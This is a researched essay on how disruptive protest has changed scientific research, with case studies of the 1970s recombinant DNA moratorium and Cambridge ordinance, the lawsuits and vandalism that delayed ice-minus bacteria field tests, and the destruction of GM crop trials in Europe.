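# How Disruptive Protest Has Changed Scientific Research, and What This Predicts for AI

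## What does it mean for protest to redirect research?

Disruptive protest interferes with the normal running of its target. Since the 1960s, people have used it against many kinds of scientific research. They have occupied university laboratories, blockaded nuclear sites, uprooted experimental crops, broken into animal facilities and threatened the scientists who worked there. Many protesters wanted a line of research to stop. Others, especially AIDS activists, wanted more research, sooner and on different terms. More recently, protesters have gone to the offices of companies that develop advanced AI.

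A protest redirects research when the research changes and would not have changed, or not at that time, without the protest. Both conditions are easy to misjudge. For example, a laboratory that closes after a sit-in may reopen in another country, or it may have been about to lose its grant anyway.

### Kinds of protest

Protest against a laboratory ranges from petitions to threats against someone's family. The mildest kind, lawful demonstration, covers marches, petitions, authorised rallies and most boycotts. A rally that doesn't stop anyone in the building from working is not disruptive, but it still matters here because lawful and disruptive protesters often pursue the same target, and either group may have caused what followed.

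According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, the most widely accepted account of civil disobedience is the philosopher John Rawls's. He defines it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or government policies. Sitting down in a laboratory corridor and waiting for the police fits this definition well.

In undercover exposure, someone gets into a facility, by taking a job there or by other means, secretly records what happens, and publishes it. Philosophers disagree about whether a secret act can count as civil disobedience. Some say it can if the person later takes responsibility, as Edward Snowden did after leaking files on US surveillance. The laboratory's work continues during the recording, and the disruption begins when the material is publicized.

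Scholars disagree about whether property destruction is violence. In their 2023 review, *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues count any direct harm to people or property as violence. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treat property damage as neither violent nor non-violent, and others allow minor, selective damage within non-violence. For research, it is useful to distinguish property destruction from threats against people because a laboratory can often replace plants or equipment, given time and money, whereas threats and harassment can make researchers, and colleagues who hear about them, less willing to continue.

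Direct action cuts across these kinds. It aims to stop or change an activity rather than to persuade those who govern it. People who take animals out of a laboratory mainly want to spare those animals, even if the act also sends a message. The two aims can overlap in practice. Martin Luther King Jr. used the term for action that would create a crisis and so "inevitably open the door to negotiation".

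Studies of social movements have not settled whether disruption works better than moderation. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reviews the older evidence. A study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 linked disruptive tactics with success. Among Italian strikes from 1878 to 1903, violent ones did worse than peaceful ones, but a study of French strikes suggested the opposite. Shuman and colleagues explain some of the conflict by differences in audience. Lawful, peaceful protest seems better at mobilising people who already sympathise, and disruptive protest better at getting resistant people to support a change of policy. But neither effect means that research has changed, because public opinion about a field can shift while the field carries on as before.

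### Research agendas and the four outcomes

A research agenda is the set of questions that researchers in a field choose to study, can get funding for and have permission to pursue. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes a struggle over this agenda among academic scientists, government funders, industry and civil society organisations.

One older scheme for sorting the pressures on research comes from a body that advised the US Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment, in *The Regulatory Environment for Science* (1986), divided controls by the stage they affect: the choice of topic, the procedures, or the release of results. That works well for rules. Protest needs a slightly different scheme, because protesters can delay work or push it across a border without any rule changing. Four outcomes cover most of what they might alter:

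- topic: which research scientists do
- pace: how fast they do it
- place: where it happens, and who does it
- oversight: the rules it has to follow, such as permits, ethics committees and containment standards

Protest often changes the pace, place or topic of research without changing all three. A moratorium, meaning an agreed or compulsory temporary halt, changes the pace, and it changes the topic only if it becomes permanent. Displacement means that research continues in another country, institution, species or method after protest ends it at the original site. A move abroad changes the place of research. A switch from monkeys to mice may also change the topic, since studies of mice cannot answer every question that studies of monkeys can.

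Looking at a single outcome can also be misleading. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb describes two researchers who studied how the US civil rights movement affected equal employment law. One counted the sponsors of bills and found that protest had no influence, while the other scored how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong influence.

### Undone science

Protesters object to existing research, but often they also want research that nobody is doing. In *Science Studies and Activism*, Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues (2002) raised this as "the problem of undone science", the possibility that a whole field's research is systematically skewed. They suggested causes including cultural blind spots, the exclusion of people with a stake in the results, and the momentum of work already under way. Frickel and colleagues then developed the idea through four sets of interviews and fieldwork.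 They defined undone science as research that social movements or civil society organisations think is worth doing but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored.

In one of their cases, people who live beside refineries and chemical plants suspect that the fumes make them ill. To get a broad picture of air quality, regulators sample for twenty-four hours every sixth day and compare averages with the legal standard. Residents began taking their own samples with cheap devices called buckets, which catch a few minutes of air, for instance while a plant is burning off gas. In Norco, Louisiana, they recorded very high concentrations of toxic compounds, and Shell Chemical began an extensive monitoring programme of its own. The residents got more research but not quite an answer, because they were worried about short peaks and Shell's programme also measured long-term averages.

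Protest movements can also lead researchers to leave work undone. One of the four studies drew on interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious US universities. Those who used animals described threats against colleagues, and many said they had censored themselves as a result. One avoided primates and worked only with mice and fruit flies. In a chilling effect like this, researchers avoid a topic, method or public statement because they fear the consequences, even though nobody has forbidden it. The interviewers chose fields to capture the range of such experiences, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

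The same organisation can oppose some research while calling for other research, as Greenpeace did with chlorinated chemicals and alternatives to them. Woodhouse and colleagues concede that there is no neutral standard for how much research of each kind a society ought to have. Calling research "undone science" means only that a particular group wants it done, whether or not the group is right.

### Five routes from protest to research

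Kolb complains that many studies of social movements find a correlation between protest and change but never explain how protest led to the change. Protest could change research in at least five ways. The examples below are invented.

1. Protesters destroy work or raise its cost. The loss may be a season's data, or money that goes on guards and fences instead of experiments. *Example: intruders ruin a wheat trial a week before harvest, and the breeder spends the next year's equipment budget on security.*

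2. Protesters deter researchers. This can reach people whom no protester has ever heard of, since news of one attack serves as a warning to a whole field. It is also the hardest route to document: a field's agenda can shift while its funding stays much the same. *Example: a doctoral student reads about threats to a scientist in another city and picks a different thesis topic.*

3. Protesters press the organisations that a laboratory depends on, such as its university, suppliers, customers or funders. These may have little at stake in the research and so give way sooner than the scientists would. *Example: a courier firm stops delivering to a laboratory after pickets appear at its depots.*

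4. Protesters prompt courts, councils or legislatures to act. The result can bind laboratories that never saw a protest. It can also go against the protesters, if legislators respond by protecting the researchers. *Example: a blockade draws attention to a laboratory beside a reservoir, and the town council votes to require a permit.*

5. Protesters change which questions count as legitimate. No one need feel threatened for this to work. Alcohol researchers told the interviewers in the study by Frickel and colleagues that Alcoholics Anonymous had been so successful in defining treatment as lifelong abstinence that trials of moderate drinking had become nearly taboo. *Example: patients interrupt a medical conference, and a year later the main funder starts asking applicants how each treatment affects daily life.*

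A single campaign may affect research through several routes, and these can work against each other. Threats might scare some researchers out of a field but also persuade a government to pay to protect those who stay.

### Telling protest apart from everything else

In 1995 Shell announced a plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called a boycott, drivers avoided Shell's petrol stations, sales fell, and within weeks the company dropped the plan. Giugni uses the case to argue that even when the link between protest and result looks unusually clear, we cannot rule out in advance that someone else, perhaps a politician, changed the company's mind.

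Protest tends to arrive together with lawsuits, accidents, falling demand for a product and doubts among scientists themselves. In *Disrupting Science*, Moore (2007) studied American scientists who campaigned against military ties between 1945 and 1975, when scientists lost much of their unchallenged authority. Protest contributed to this loss, but so did growing regulation, market pressures and visible disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Many of the critics were scientists themselves.

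New rules that follow a protest are especially uncertain evidence of its influence, because some of them would probably have been adopted anyway. The Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1986 that American society was regulating all kinds of institutions more heavily, and that the regulation of science may simply have been part of that trend.

The causes also influence one another. An accident can give protesters an audience, and protesters can bring the lawsuit that halts a project. In such cases nobody can say that protest was, for example, 30% responsible, but we can ask what would have happened to the research without the protest. Four tests help answer that question.

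Timing is the simplest test of whether protest caused a change in research. If funding was already falling before the first demonstration, protest did not start the decline, though it may have sped it up. If an accident came just before both the protest and the change, the timing is weaker evidence for the effect of protest, because the accident could have caused both.

A better test is to compare with places that had the same technology and similar markets but little or no protest. Researchers, however, tend to study places where protest was strong. Kolb notes that comparative work on anti-nuclear movements includes France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States far more often than Belgium, Canada, Luxembourg or Japan, where mobilisation was weak. Without countries like these, it is almost impossible to test whether the strength of a movement made a difference. Even a good comparison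 is imperfect, because scientists in countries with little protest read about protests elsewhere and may be influenced by them.

Decision-makers' stated reasons are most helpful when they come from minutes or letters written at the time. Public statements can mislead in either direction. A company that gave in to protesters may cite costs instead, and one whose project was failing may blame protesters.

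The last test is whether the work resumed elsewhere. This mainly shows how far the protest's effect reached, but it also gives evidence about what caused the closure. If other laboratories took up the same experiments, scientists had not lost interest in them, which makes protest a more likely cause.

### An invented case

Suppose a university laboratory keeps forty monkeys for research on memory. Protesters picket it for eight months and block the entrance for three days, and two of its five scientists receive threatening letters. In the ninth month, the university closes the laboratory. Its grant has fourteen months left, and the building needs expensive repairs. Two of the scientists join an institute abroad and restart the monkey experiments eighteen months later. The other three stay and study memory in human volunteers. The university sets up a committee to review all its remaining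 animal research.

| Outcome | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The monkey experiments continue abroad; three scientists now ask questions that suit human volunteers | Small change |
| Pace | The monkey experiments lose eighteen months | Slower |
| Place | The monkey experiments move to another country, with a smaller team | Large change |
| Oversight | The university reviews animal research more strictly; the institute abroad keeps its existing rules | Stricter at home only |

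The timing fits protest as the cause, but it would also fit a university that wanted to avoid a repair bill. Suppose that three similar laboratories, with equally old buildings and the same funder, had no protests and stayed open. That suggests protest was the cause, though three cases are only modest evidence. Suppose too that the university board's minutes list security costs first and repairs second, which also points towards protest. The work did resume, so the experiments were still of scientific interest.

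The evidence suggests that protest closed the laboratory, perhaps a year or two before its grant and building would have forced it to close anyway. Campaigners who wanted to close laboratories can call this a victory, but we can't tell whether it reduced the number of monkeys used in experiments worldwide without knowing how many the institute abroad now keeps.

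## Did protest change which gene-splicing experiments were done, and when?

Gene splicing is an awkward case because scientists stopped some of the research themselves before anyone protested. Public opposition came later and had narrower effects than its reputation suggests. It delayed one class of laboratory experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for seven months in 1976 and 1977. In the 1980s it helped keep engineered bacteria out of open fields for about four years, though lawsuits contributed far more to this delay than protests or vandalism did.

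### The scientists' own moratorium

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that combines pieces from different organisms. To make it, a researcher takes small loops of DNA out of bacteria, cuts them open with an enzyme and mixes them with cut-up DNA from another organism, such as a frog. Some of the loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The researcher puts these back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* dates the first reports of the technique to 1972.

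Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had put off an experiment even before that. In 1971 he was planning to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into a virus that infects *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms* (Pendorf, 1985) reports that Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, "had a fit" when he heard about the plan. Pollack warned that if the new virus escaped, it might survive in people's gut bacteria and expose them to DNA that causes tumours. Berg thought about it for months before postponing the experiment.

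Other scientists had similar worries, and those at a 1973 conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 its eleven members published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in which they asked scientists everywhere to hold off from two kinds of experiment. One would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, if they were neither already. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. It admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated", and that scientists would have to postpone or even abandon some worthwhile work.

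Many scientists objected, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They recommended that most experiments go ahead with suitable precautions. The day after the conference ended, an advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, met for the first time to turn the precautions into rules.

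Protest doesn't explain this first halt. A colleague raised the objection that stopped Berg, and there was not yet a public campaign against gene splicing for the committee to head off. The scientists could still have been trying to regulate themselves before outsiders did, and the general loss of trust in science that Moore describes may well have been on their minds.

### How containment levels sorted the experiments

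Under the guidelines that NIH announced in June 1976, a scientist who wanted to splice genes had to look up two numbers.

The first, from P1 to P4, described the room. P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory, like those in every hospital. At P2, scientists did some operations inside safety cabinets. A P3 laboratory had lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so air flowed in, not out. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

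The second number described the bacterium. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which does not usually settle in the human gut. EK2 meant a version researchers had crippled, for example by making it depend on nutrients scarce outside the laboratory. For EK3, they also had to show in animals or people that the crippled strain failed to survive.

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) sets out which combination each experiment needed. The strictest levels applied to "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist chops up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the fragments without knowing what each contains. Primate DNA ranked as the most hazardous because primate tissue might carry viruses that infect humans. A shotgun experiment with it needed either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3. But by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 strain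 for approval, so scientists could do this work only in the few existing P4 laboratories. A scientist who first purified the DNA to 99%, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, could drop one level.

NIH put some experiments off limits altogether. Among them were those that used DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or genes for potent toxins such as botulinum. Nobody could deliberately release an engineered organism outdoors, which later mattered a good deal. (British scientists worked under similar rules that year, but without outright prohibitions.)

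The guidelines changed where and how quickly most researchers could do an experiment more than what they could study. Researchers could still study mouse genes, but they had to find or build a P3 laboratory first. The rules applied only to institutions that took federal money for the work, so private companies could ignore them.

### Cambridge stops the P3 and P4 experiments

Harvard decided to build such a laboratory in its old Biological Laboratories, in the middle of Cambridge. On 8 June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, ran the headline "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts how the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up the story. Vellucci had long feuded with the university and once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park.

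The city council held its first hearing on 23 June, the day NIH announced its guidelines. High-school students sang "This Land Is Your Land", and residents picketed outside with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Vellucci tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning technical abbreviations. Scientists spoke on both sides. This was lawful protest and local politics, and nobody occupied a laboratory.

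At the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at P3 and P4. Work at lower containment levels continued at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1976) argued that the council had restricted the wrong experiments. NIH had ranked the experiments by judgement, without measuring the risks. If the ranking was wrong, the paper argued, residents were in more danger from the "safe" experiments, because those had almost no physical barriers around them.

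In the autumn the council extended the halt by three months, this time unanimously. Strike, in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*, reports that the scientists had already agreed to the extension, though Vellucci's side could present it as a victory. Daniel Hayes, who chaired the citizens' review board, said the board had brought it to the council as a *fait accompli*. Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and defended the research, was "fully sympathetic".

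The review board had no gene-splicing experts. Its members included a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a hospital nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a physician. They listened to about 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. Around the turn of the year, they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.

The council passed this law on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. Vellucci's earlier motion for a complete ban had failed. Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who steered the recommendations through, doubted that a ban would have worked, predicting that scientists would move the research elsewhere. If they couldn't do it in their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

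The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to everyone in the city, including companies. It required the crippled EK2 bacteria in every P3 experiment and banned anything that NIH considered more hazardous than P3 with EK2. Laboratories had to monitor workers' health and keep out rodents and insects. The pest rule followed a public debate in which the Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate George Wald said that the ants in Harvard's Biological Laboratories could not be eradicated. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review all proposals, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

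The council's two decisions affected shotgun experiments in *E. coli* as follows.

| Source of the DNA | Level under the 1976 NIH guidelines | In Cambridge during the halt | In Cambridge under the ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 + EK1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Most plants | P2 + EK1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Frogs and most other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 + EK2 | Allowed | Allowed |
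| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 + EK2 | Stopped | Allowed |
| Primates (adult tissue) | P4 + EK2 or P3 + EK3 | Stopped | Banned |

The halt mainly affected experiments with DNA from warm-blooded animals and from animal viruses. Only the ban on the most hazardous class of experiments could have permanently changed what scientists studied, but even that ban could be lifted for particular experiments, because the councillors had tied it to NIH's ranking. Whenever NIH moved an experiment to a lower level, scientists in Cambridge could do it once the city's committee approved.

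### What the halt cost Harvard and MIT

The halt officially lasted seven months, but it delayed experiments by much less because neither university's new facilities were ready when it began. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported in February 1977 that MIT's laboratories had been ready since late December and that Harvard's would not be finished until early June. Based on those dates, the halt delayed P3 work in the new laboratories by about six weeks at MIT and not at all at Harvard.

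Many Harvard scientists remembered it differently. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* describes their bitterness at watching rivals elsewhere make discoveries. In the spring of 1977, University of California researchers made a discovery that a Harvard group said it could have pursued if the rules had allowed it. But by then the council had lifted the halt, and Harvard still had no finished laboratory for the work. The complaint is justified only if the controversy had also slowed construction of the laboratory or the planning of experiments.

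Protest may have changed which experiments were done and when. Harvard's $600,000 laboratory was due to open in June 1977, but it was still a few days from opening in October 1978, after the city's new committee had approved its safety precautions (Chira 1978, *Send In The Clones*). It is unclear how much of this sixteen-month delay was due to the city and how much to ordinary building delays. By then NIH was about to relax its guidelines, so Harvard may have built a safer laboratory than it needed.

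### Did the ordinance make Cambridge a biotechnology centre?

Cambridge now has one of the world's densest clusters of biotechnology companies, and several people who were there in 1976 give the ordinance some of the credit. Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist who attended the first hearing and later co-founded the drug company Biogen, told GBH News in 2026 that settled rules "took away a lot of uncertainty". David Clem, then a councillor, agrees. The timing is consistent with their view. In 1981 the council extended the ordinance to large-scale commercial research and manufacturing, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Biogen opened its first US facility in the city in 1983. Cambridge Day reports that about 130 companies hold permits there today.

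The claim is plausible. A company planning to spend millions on a laboratory would want assurance that the city would not shut it down, and Cambridge had already debated the issue. But the witnesses are speaking fifty years later, and some have reasons to favor this account. Clem became one of the main developers of laboratory buildings in the area, and the city official who makes the same case to Cambridge Day chairs the committee that enforces the rules.

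Comparison with other towns also suggests that the ordinance deserves limited credit for the industry's growth in Cambridge. Talbot lists others that made the NIH guidelines compulsory, including Princeton, Amherst and Waltham. Clear local rules were not enough to create an industry, since Amherst had them and did not become known for one. Cambridge had Harvard and MIT, with two future Nobel laureates in gene research, Sharp and Walter Gilbert, on their staffs, and would surely have attracted companies under almost any tolerable rules. At most, the ordinance may have persuaded some firms to settle in Cambridge rather than a neighbouring town. It is clearer that strict local oversight did not drive the industry away, though many scientists had feared it would.

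### Congress fails to act, and NIH loosens its rules

In March 1977, protesters led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin used chants and banners to interrupt a public forum on gene splicing held by the National Academy of Sciences in Washington. Any effect on research is hard to find. The forum continued, and Pendorf was still using its published transcript in 1985 to explain gene splicing to lawyers.

Legislation looked like a bigger threat to researchers. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA and were mainly interested in extending the NIH guidelines to private companies. More than 100 witnesses testified, but none of the bills reached the floor of either house.

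The Cambridge protest contributed to the failure. After its experience with the city council, Harvard wanted a federal law that would override stricter local ones. Harvard and two other universities formed Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. When an amendment weakened the override clause in a House bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Senator Edward Kennedy, who sponsored the Senate version, defended the right of towns to set their own standards. Chira identifies this dispute as the main controversy over the legislation. The local protest had thus led universities to support federal regulation, but only in a form that other supporters of regulation would not accept.

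Meanwhile, NIH was relaxing its existing rules. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserted DNA could not make it cause disease. In December 1978, NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted some completely. It then revised the guidelines about every three months, mostly to loosen them. By 1983, scientists had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

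Critics suspected that NIH wanted softer standards in place before Congress could make them law. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who had testified in Cambridge, said "there's only one way these restrictions are going, and that's down". Talbot, then speaking for NIH, replied that the proposals were older than the bills before Congress in 1978. They were, but the advisory committee drafted them in the spring of 1977, when Congress was already considering earlier bills, so the dates don't show whether the critics were right. The Falmouth evidence would probably have led to looser rules in any case.

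However, the 1978 revision reserved at least 6 of the 25 voting seats on NIH's advisory committee for people with knowledge of law, ethics, public attitudes and similar subjects. It also required every university's own safety committee to include at least two outsiders to represent the surrounding community. Cambridge had required one such outsider since February 1977. NIH may have been following the city's example, though NIH's advisory committee had asked for lay members of its own as early as 1976.

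### Taking engineered bacteria outdoors

The next dispute was over the ban on releasing engineered organisms. Some bacteria that live on leaves, such as *Pseudomonas syringae*, make a protein that helps ice crystals form. In 1982 Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, found that removing one gene stopped the bacteria from making this protein. He hoped that young crops covered with these "ice-minus" bacteria would survive a few more degrees of frost. Advanced Genetic Sciences (AGS), a company in Oakland, developed a similar product called Frostban.

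The disputed organisms were mild. They had lost a gene and gained none, and most bacteria that naturally live on plants also cannot start ice crystals. Lindow and AGS still did not get them into a field until 1987. Most of the dates come from the Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1988) and a press release from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1985).

| Date | Lindow's ice-minus test | AGS's Frostban test |
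|---|---|---|
| 1983 | April: NIH's advisory committee approves it. September: Rifkin's foundation and others sue NIH | AGS first applies for permission |
| 1984 | May: a federal judge blocks the test and bars NIH from approving others | November: AGS notifies EPA, which has just issued an interim policy |
| 1985 | February: an appeals court lifts the general bar but keeps this test on hold | July: AGS applies for a permit. November: EPA grants it |
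| Early 1986 | May: EPA approves the test | January: Monterey County imposes a 45-day ban. March: EPA suspends the permit. April: the county bans tests for a year |
| Late 1986 | August: a state judge stops the test two days before it is due, and the university gives up for the year | December: AGS applies to test in another county |
| Early 1987 | | February: EPA reissues the permit. March: Contra Costa County agrees |
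| April 1987 | 29 April: Lindow's team plants treated potatoes | 24 April: AGS sprays its strawberries |
| May 1987 | 26 May: intruders uproot about half the potatoes | |

Rifkin, who had interrupted the Academy's forum ten years earlier, now ran the Foundation on Economic Trends in Washington and worked mainly through the courts. The foundation's most important suit was its first, which argued that NIH had broken environmental law by approving Lindow's test without a proper study of its effects. In May 1984 Judge John Sirica agreed and issued an injunction. The appeals court narrowed the injunction in February 1985, but it also found that NIH had not adequately considered whether it needed a full environmental impact statement (Environmental Law Reporter, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1985).

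### Who caused the delay?

Lindow's test took place four years after NIH's committee approved it. No court order blocked the test for the first thirteen months, although the lawsuit was pending for eight of them. Rifkin and the government both caused the next two years of delay, from the injunction until EPA's approval in May 1986. Rifkin was able to win the injunction because NIH had not done the paperwork. Once the court had found fault with NIH, it was unclear who should approve such tests, or how. EPA had begun its own review in 1984, but the federal agencies did not agree on how to divide the job until 1986.

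Rifkin's challenge to the AGS permit suggests how much the unsettled rules mattered. The permit covered nearly the same bacteria, but EPA had followed an orderly procedure, and Rifkin lost in March 1986. The court found that EPA had complied with the pesticide law, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). If NIH had prepared a good environmental assessment in 1983, Lindow could probably have planted in 1984 or 1985, whatever Rifkin did. But without Rifkin, hardly anyone would have challenged NIH's approval, and the test would probably have gone ahead.

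The last nine months of Lindow's delay came from a suit in a California court. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Delays Test of Altered Bacteria by UC* lists the plaintiffs as Rifkin's foundation, a Sacramento group that campaigned about toxic substances, and four residents of Tulelake, the farming town near the test site. The judge's order lasted only 18 days, but the university decided to wait for the next potato season. About 450 people also signed a petition against the test, and one county passed a nonbinding resolution opposing it. Many residents worried less about disease than about customers refusing to buy Tulelake potatoes.

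AGS lost time in a different way. It spent a year getting through EPA's new procedure, some of which any new type of product would have needed. It then planned to spray in December 1985 or January 1986 but didn't do so until about sixteen months later. Two obstacles overlapped for most of those months, so neither explains the whole delay. First, AGS had chosen a site in Monterey County without consulting county officials, who used their zoning powers after a public hearing to keep the test out. AGS created the second obstacle itself by injecting the bacteria into about 50 fruit trees on its roof before EPA had approved any release. After this came out in February 1986, a year after the injections, EPA suspended the permit and fined AGS $20,000, which it later reduced to $13,000.

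Vandalism caused almost no delay. In the early hours of 24 April 1987, intruders entered the fenced plot at Brentwood, in Contra Costa County, and uprooted most of the strawberry plants. AGS nearly called off the test but sprayed that morning. Baskin (1987), who was among the reporters outside the fence, describes the scene in *Testing The Future*. A scientist in a white protective suit walked up and down with a garden sprayer while some 60 vacuum pumps sampled the air for EPA, and a lone protester from the radical environmental group Earth First! praised the vandals on camera. The spraying took less than half an hour. AGS later reported that treated plants survived temperatures several degrees colder than untreated ones.

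At Tulelake the damage was greater, because Lindow's experiment was already under way. With half the potato plants gone, the team could no longer study yields properly, though it could still measure how well the bacteria had established themselves on the leaves. Earth First! claimed responsibility. Activists in Europe later uprooted engineered crops on a much larger scale, but in California the intruders set researchers back less than the lawsuits, which delayed them for years.

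### Did scientists turn away from engineered microbes?

Some companies certainly did for a while. Winston Brill, research director of the biotechnology company Agracetus, telephoned colleagues around the industry and told Baskin that "more than a handful" had stopped working on engineered microbes for release. An industry association then surveyed its members, but few replied and the answers were inconclusive. Companies had reason to sound cheerful to their investors, so the silence isn't good evidence in either direction. (Isaac Rabino's later surveys put similar questions to gene-splicing scientists themselves.)

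Changes in how companies worked are easier to see. While lawsuits held up tests of their engineered strains, both Lindow and AGS field-tested frost-resisting bacteria they had made with older methods such as chemical mutation, which were cruder than gene splicing but largely unregulated. The makers of two animal vaccines took their tests abroad. Mycogen, a San Diego company, had engineered a bacterium to produce an insecticide, and it killed the bacteria before spraying them so that it wasn't releasing a live organism. Its president, Jerry Caulder, called this "a technical solution to what is basically a social problem", and said that Mycogen could switch to live bacteria the next day if the rules allowed.

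Engineered plants met much less resistance than engineered microbes. Agracetus planted altered tobacco in Wisconsin in May 1986, almost a year before the Frostban spraying, and met little protest. Rifkin considered the test but didn't oppose it, because plants are easier to contain than microbes. A company choosing between the two could see that plants would reach a field sooner. Brill said Agracetus stayed away from microbes because companies needed to make money soon and couldn't sell an engineered microbe within two years. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of protest, because ecologists and regulators were also more worried about microbes than about plants and would have asked for more tests of microbes even if Rifkin had never sued anyone.

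Some microbe projects also had problems of their own. Near St. Charles, Missouri, Monsanto wanted to test a bacterium that carried a foreign gene for an insect-killing toxin. The city council opposed the test, and county officials sent a letter threatening to sue. Twelve days after the letter, EPA asked for more data, and Monsanto shelved the project in 1987. Local opposition may have prompted EPA's request, but EPA also had good reason to ask, because the bacterium carried a toxin gene and could survive in soil. BioTechnica postponed a test in Wisconsin because it had no way to tell its altered bacteria from the ordinary ones in the soil.

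By the spring of 1988, companies were testing gene-altered bacteria again. AGS was running a second trial, on 17,500 strawberry plants, and Monsanto had tested a different bacterium in South Carolina. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* reported that investment in agricultural biotechnology had fallen over the past year. Some analysts blamed the California protests, while others thought the stock market crash of October 1987 had done much more harm. The crash would have hurt young companies even without the protests, so the fall in investment is weak evidence that protesters shrank the field.

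Oversight changed more in practice than in law. State legislators proposed several bills on engineered organisms, but the New Jersey assembly voted one down, the Illinois governor vetoed another, and a third did not pass in Texas. GAO's *Managing the Risks of Field Testing Genetically Engineered Organisms* (1988) reported that federal agencies were still extending older statutes to cover the new organisms in June 1988. Companies, however, now budgeted for public meetings. Crop Genetics International, which wanted to test a microbial pesticide, paid a former head of EPA to sit on an advisory committee and invited government scientists to help design its experiments. Lindow had to monitor the Tulelake plot so closely that he had less time for the research he wanted to do there.

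## Did destroying field trials stop research on genetically modified crops?

The people who uprooted Lindow's ice-minus potatoes in 1987 spoiled part of one season's work. European activists attacked genetically modified (GM) crops year after year from the late 1990s, and applications for new field trials in the European Union (EU) fell from 254 in 1998 to about ten a year by 2018. The attacks ended particular experiments and probably drove some public scientists out of field work, but most of the decline happened because companies no longer expected to sell GM crops in Europe.

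### What a field trial tests

In a field trial, researchers grow genetically modified plants outdoors, usually on a small plot beside ordinary plants of the same crop. There the plants face conditions that a greenhouse mostly shields them from, such as drought, wind and pests. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, explain that such trials show whether the inserted gene stays stable and how the new variety compares with others. The trials also provide the main evidence on risk, including effects on wildlife and neighbouring crops. A company needs these data before it can apply to sell the crop.

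Field results sometimes contradict laboratory results. Scientists at Rothamsted Research, an English agricultural institute, engineered wheat to give off the scent that aphids release as an alarm signal. *How to eat an idea*, an essay by one of the scientists, says that in the laboratory the wheat repelled aphids and attracted wasps that prey on them. Genetic Literacy Project's *UK GM wheat trial highlights costs of violent activism* (2015) reported that the wheat did not repel the pests outdoors. Without the field trial, the team would have had good reason to keep believing that the wheat worked.

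### How many trials did activists destroy?

Marcel Kuntz, a research director at France's national research organisation, catalogued attacks on academic and government research. By July 2010 his list covered more than 70 acts of vandalism in Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Switzerland, according to ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010). Most targeted field tests designed to assess safety. The list leaves out attacks on companies, which were common. Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors GM crops, listed maize plots destroyed in the summer of 2005 that belonged to the seed company Pioneer and to Meristem Therapeutics, which was growing maize to make proteins for medicines.

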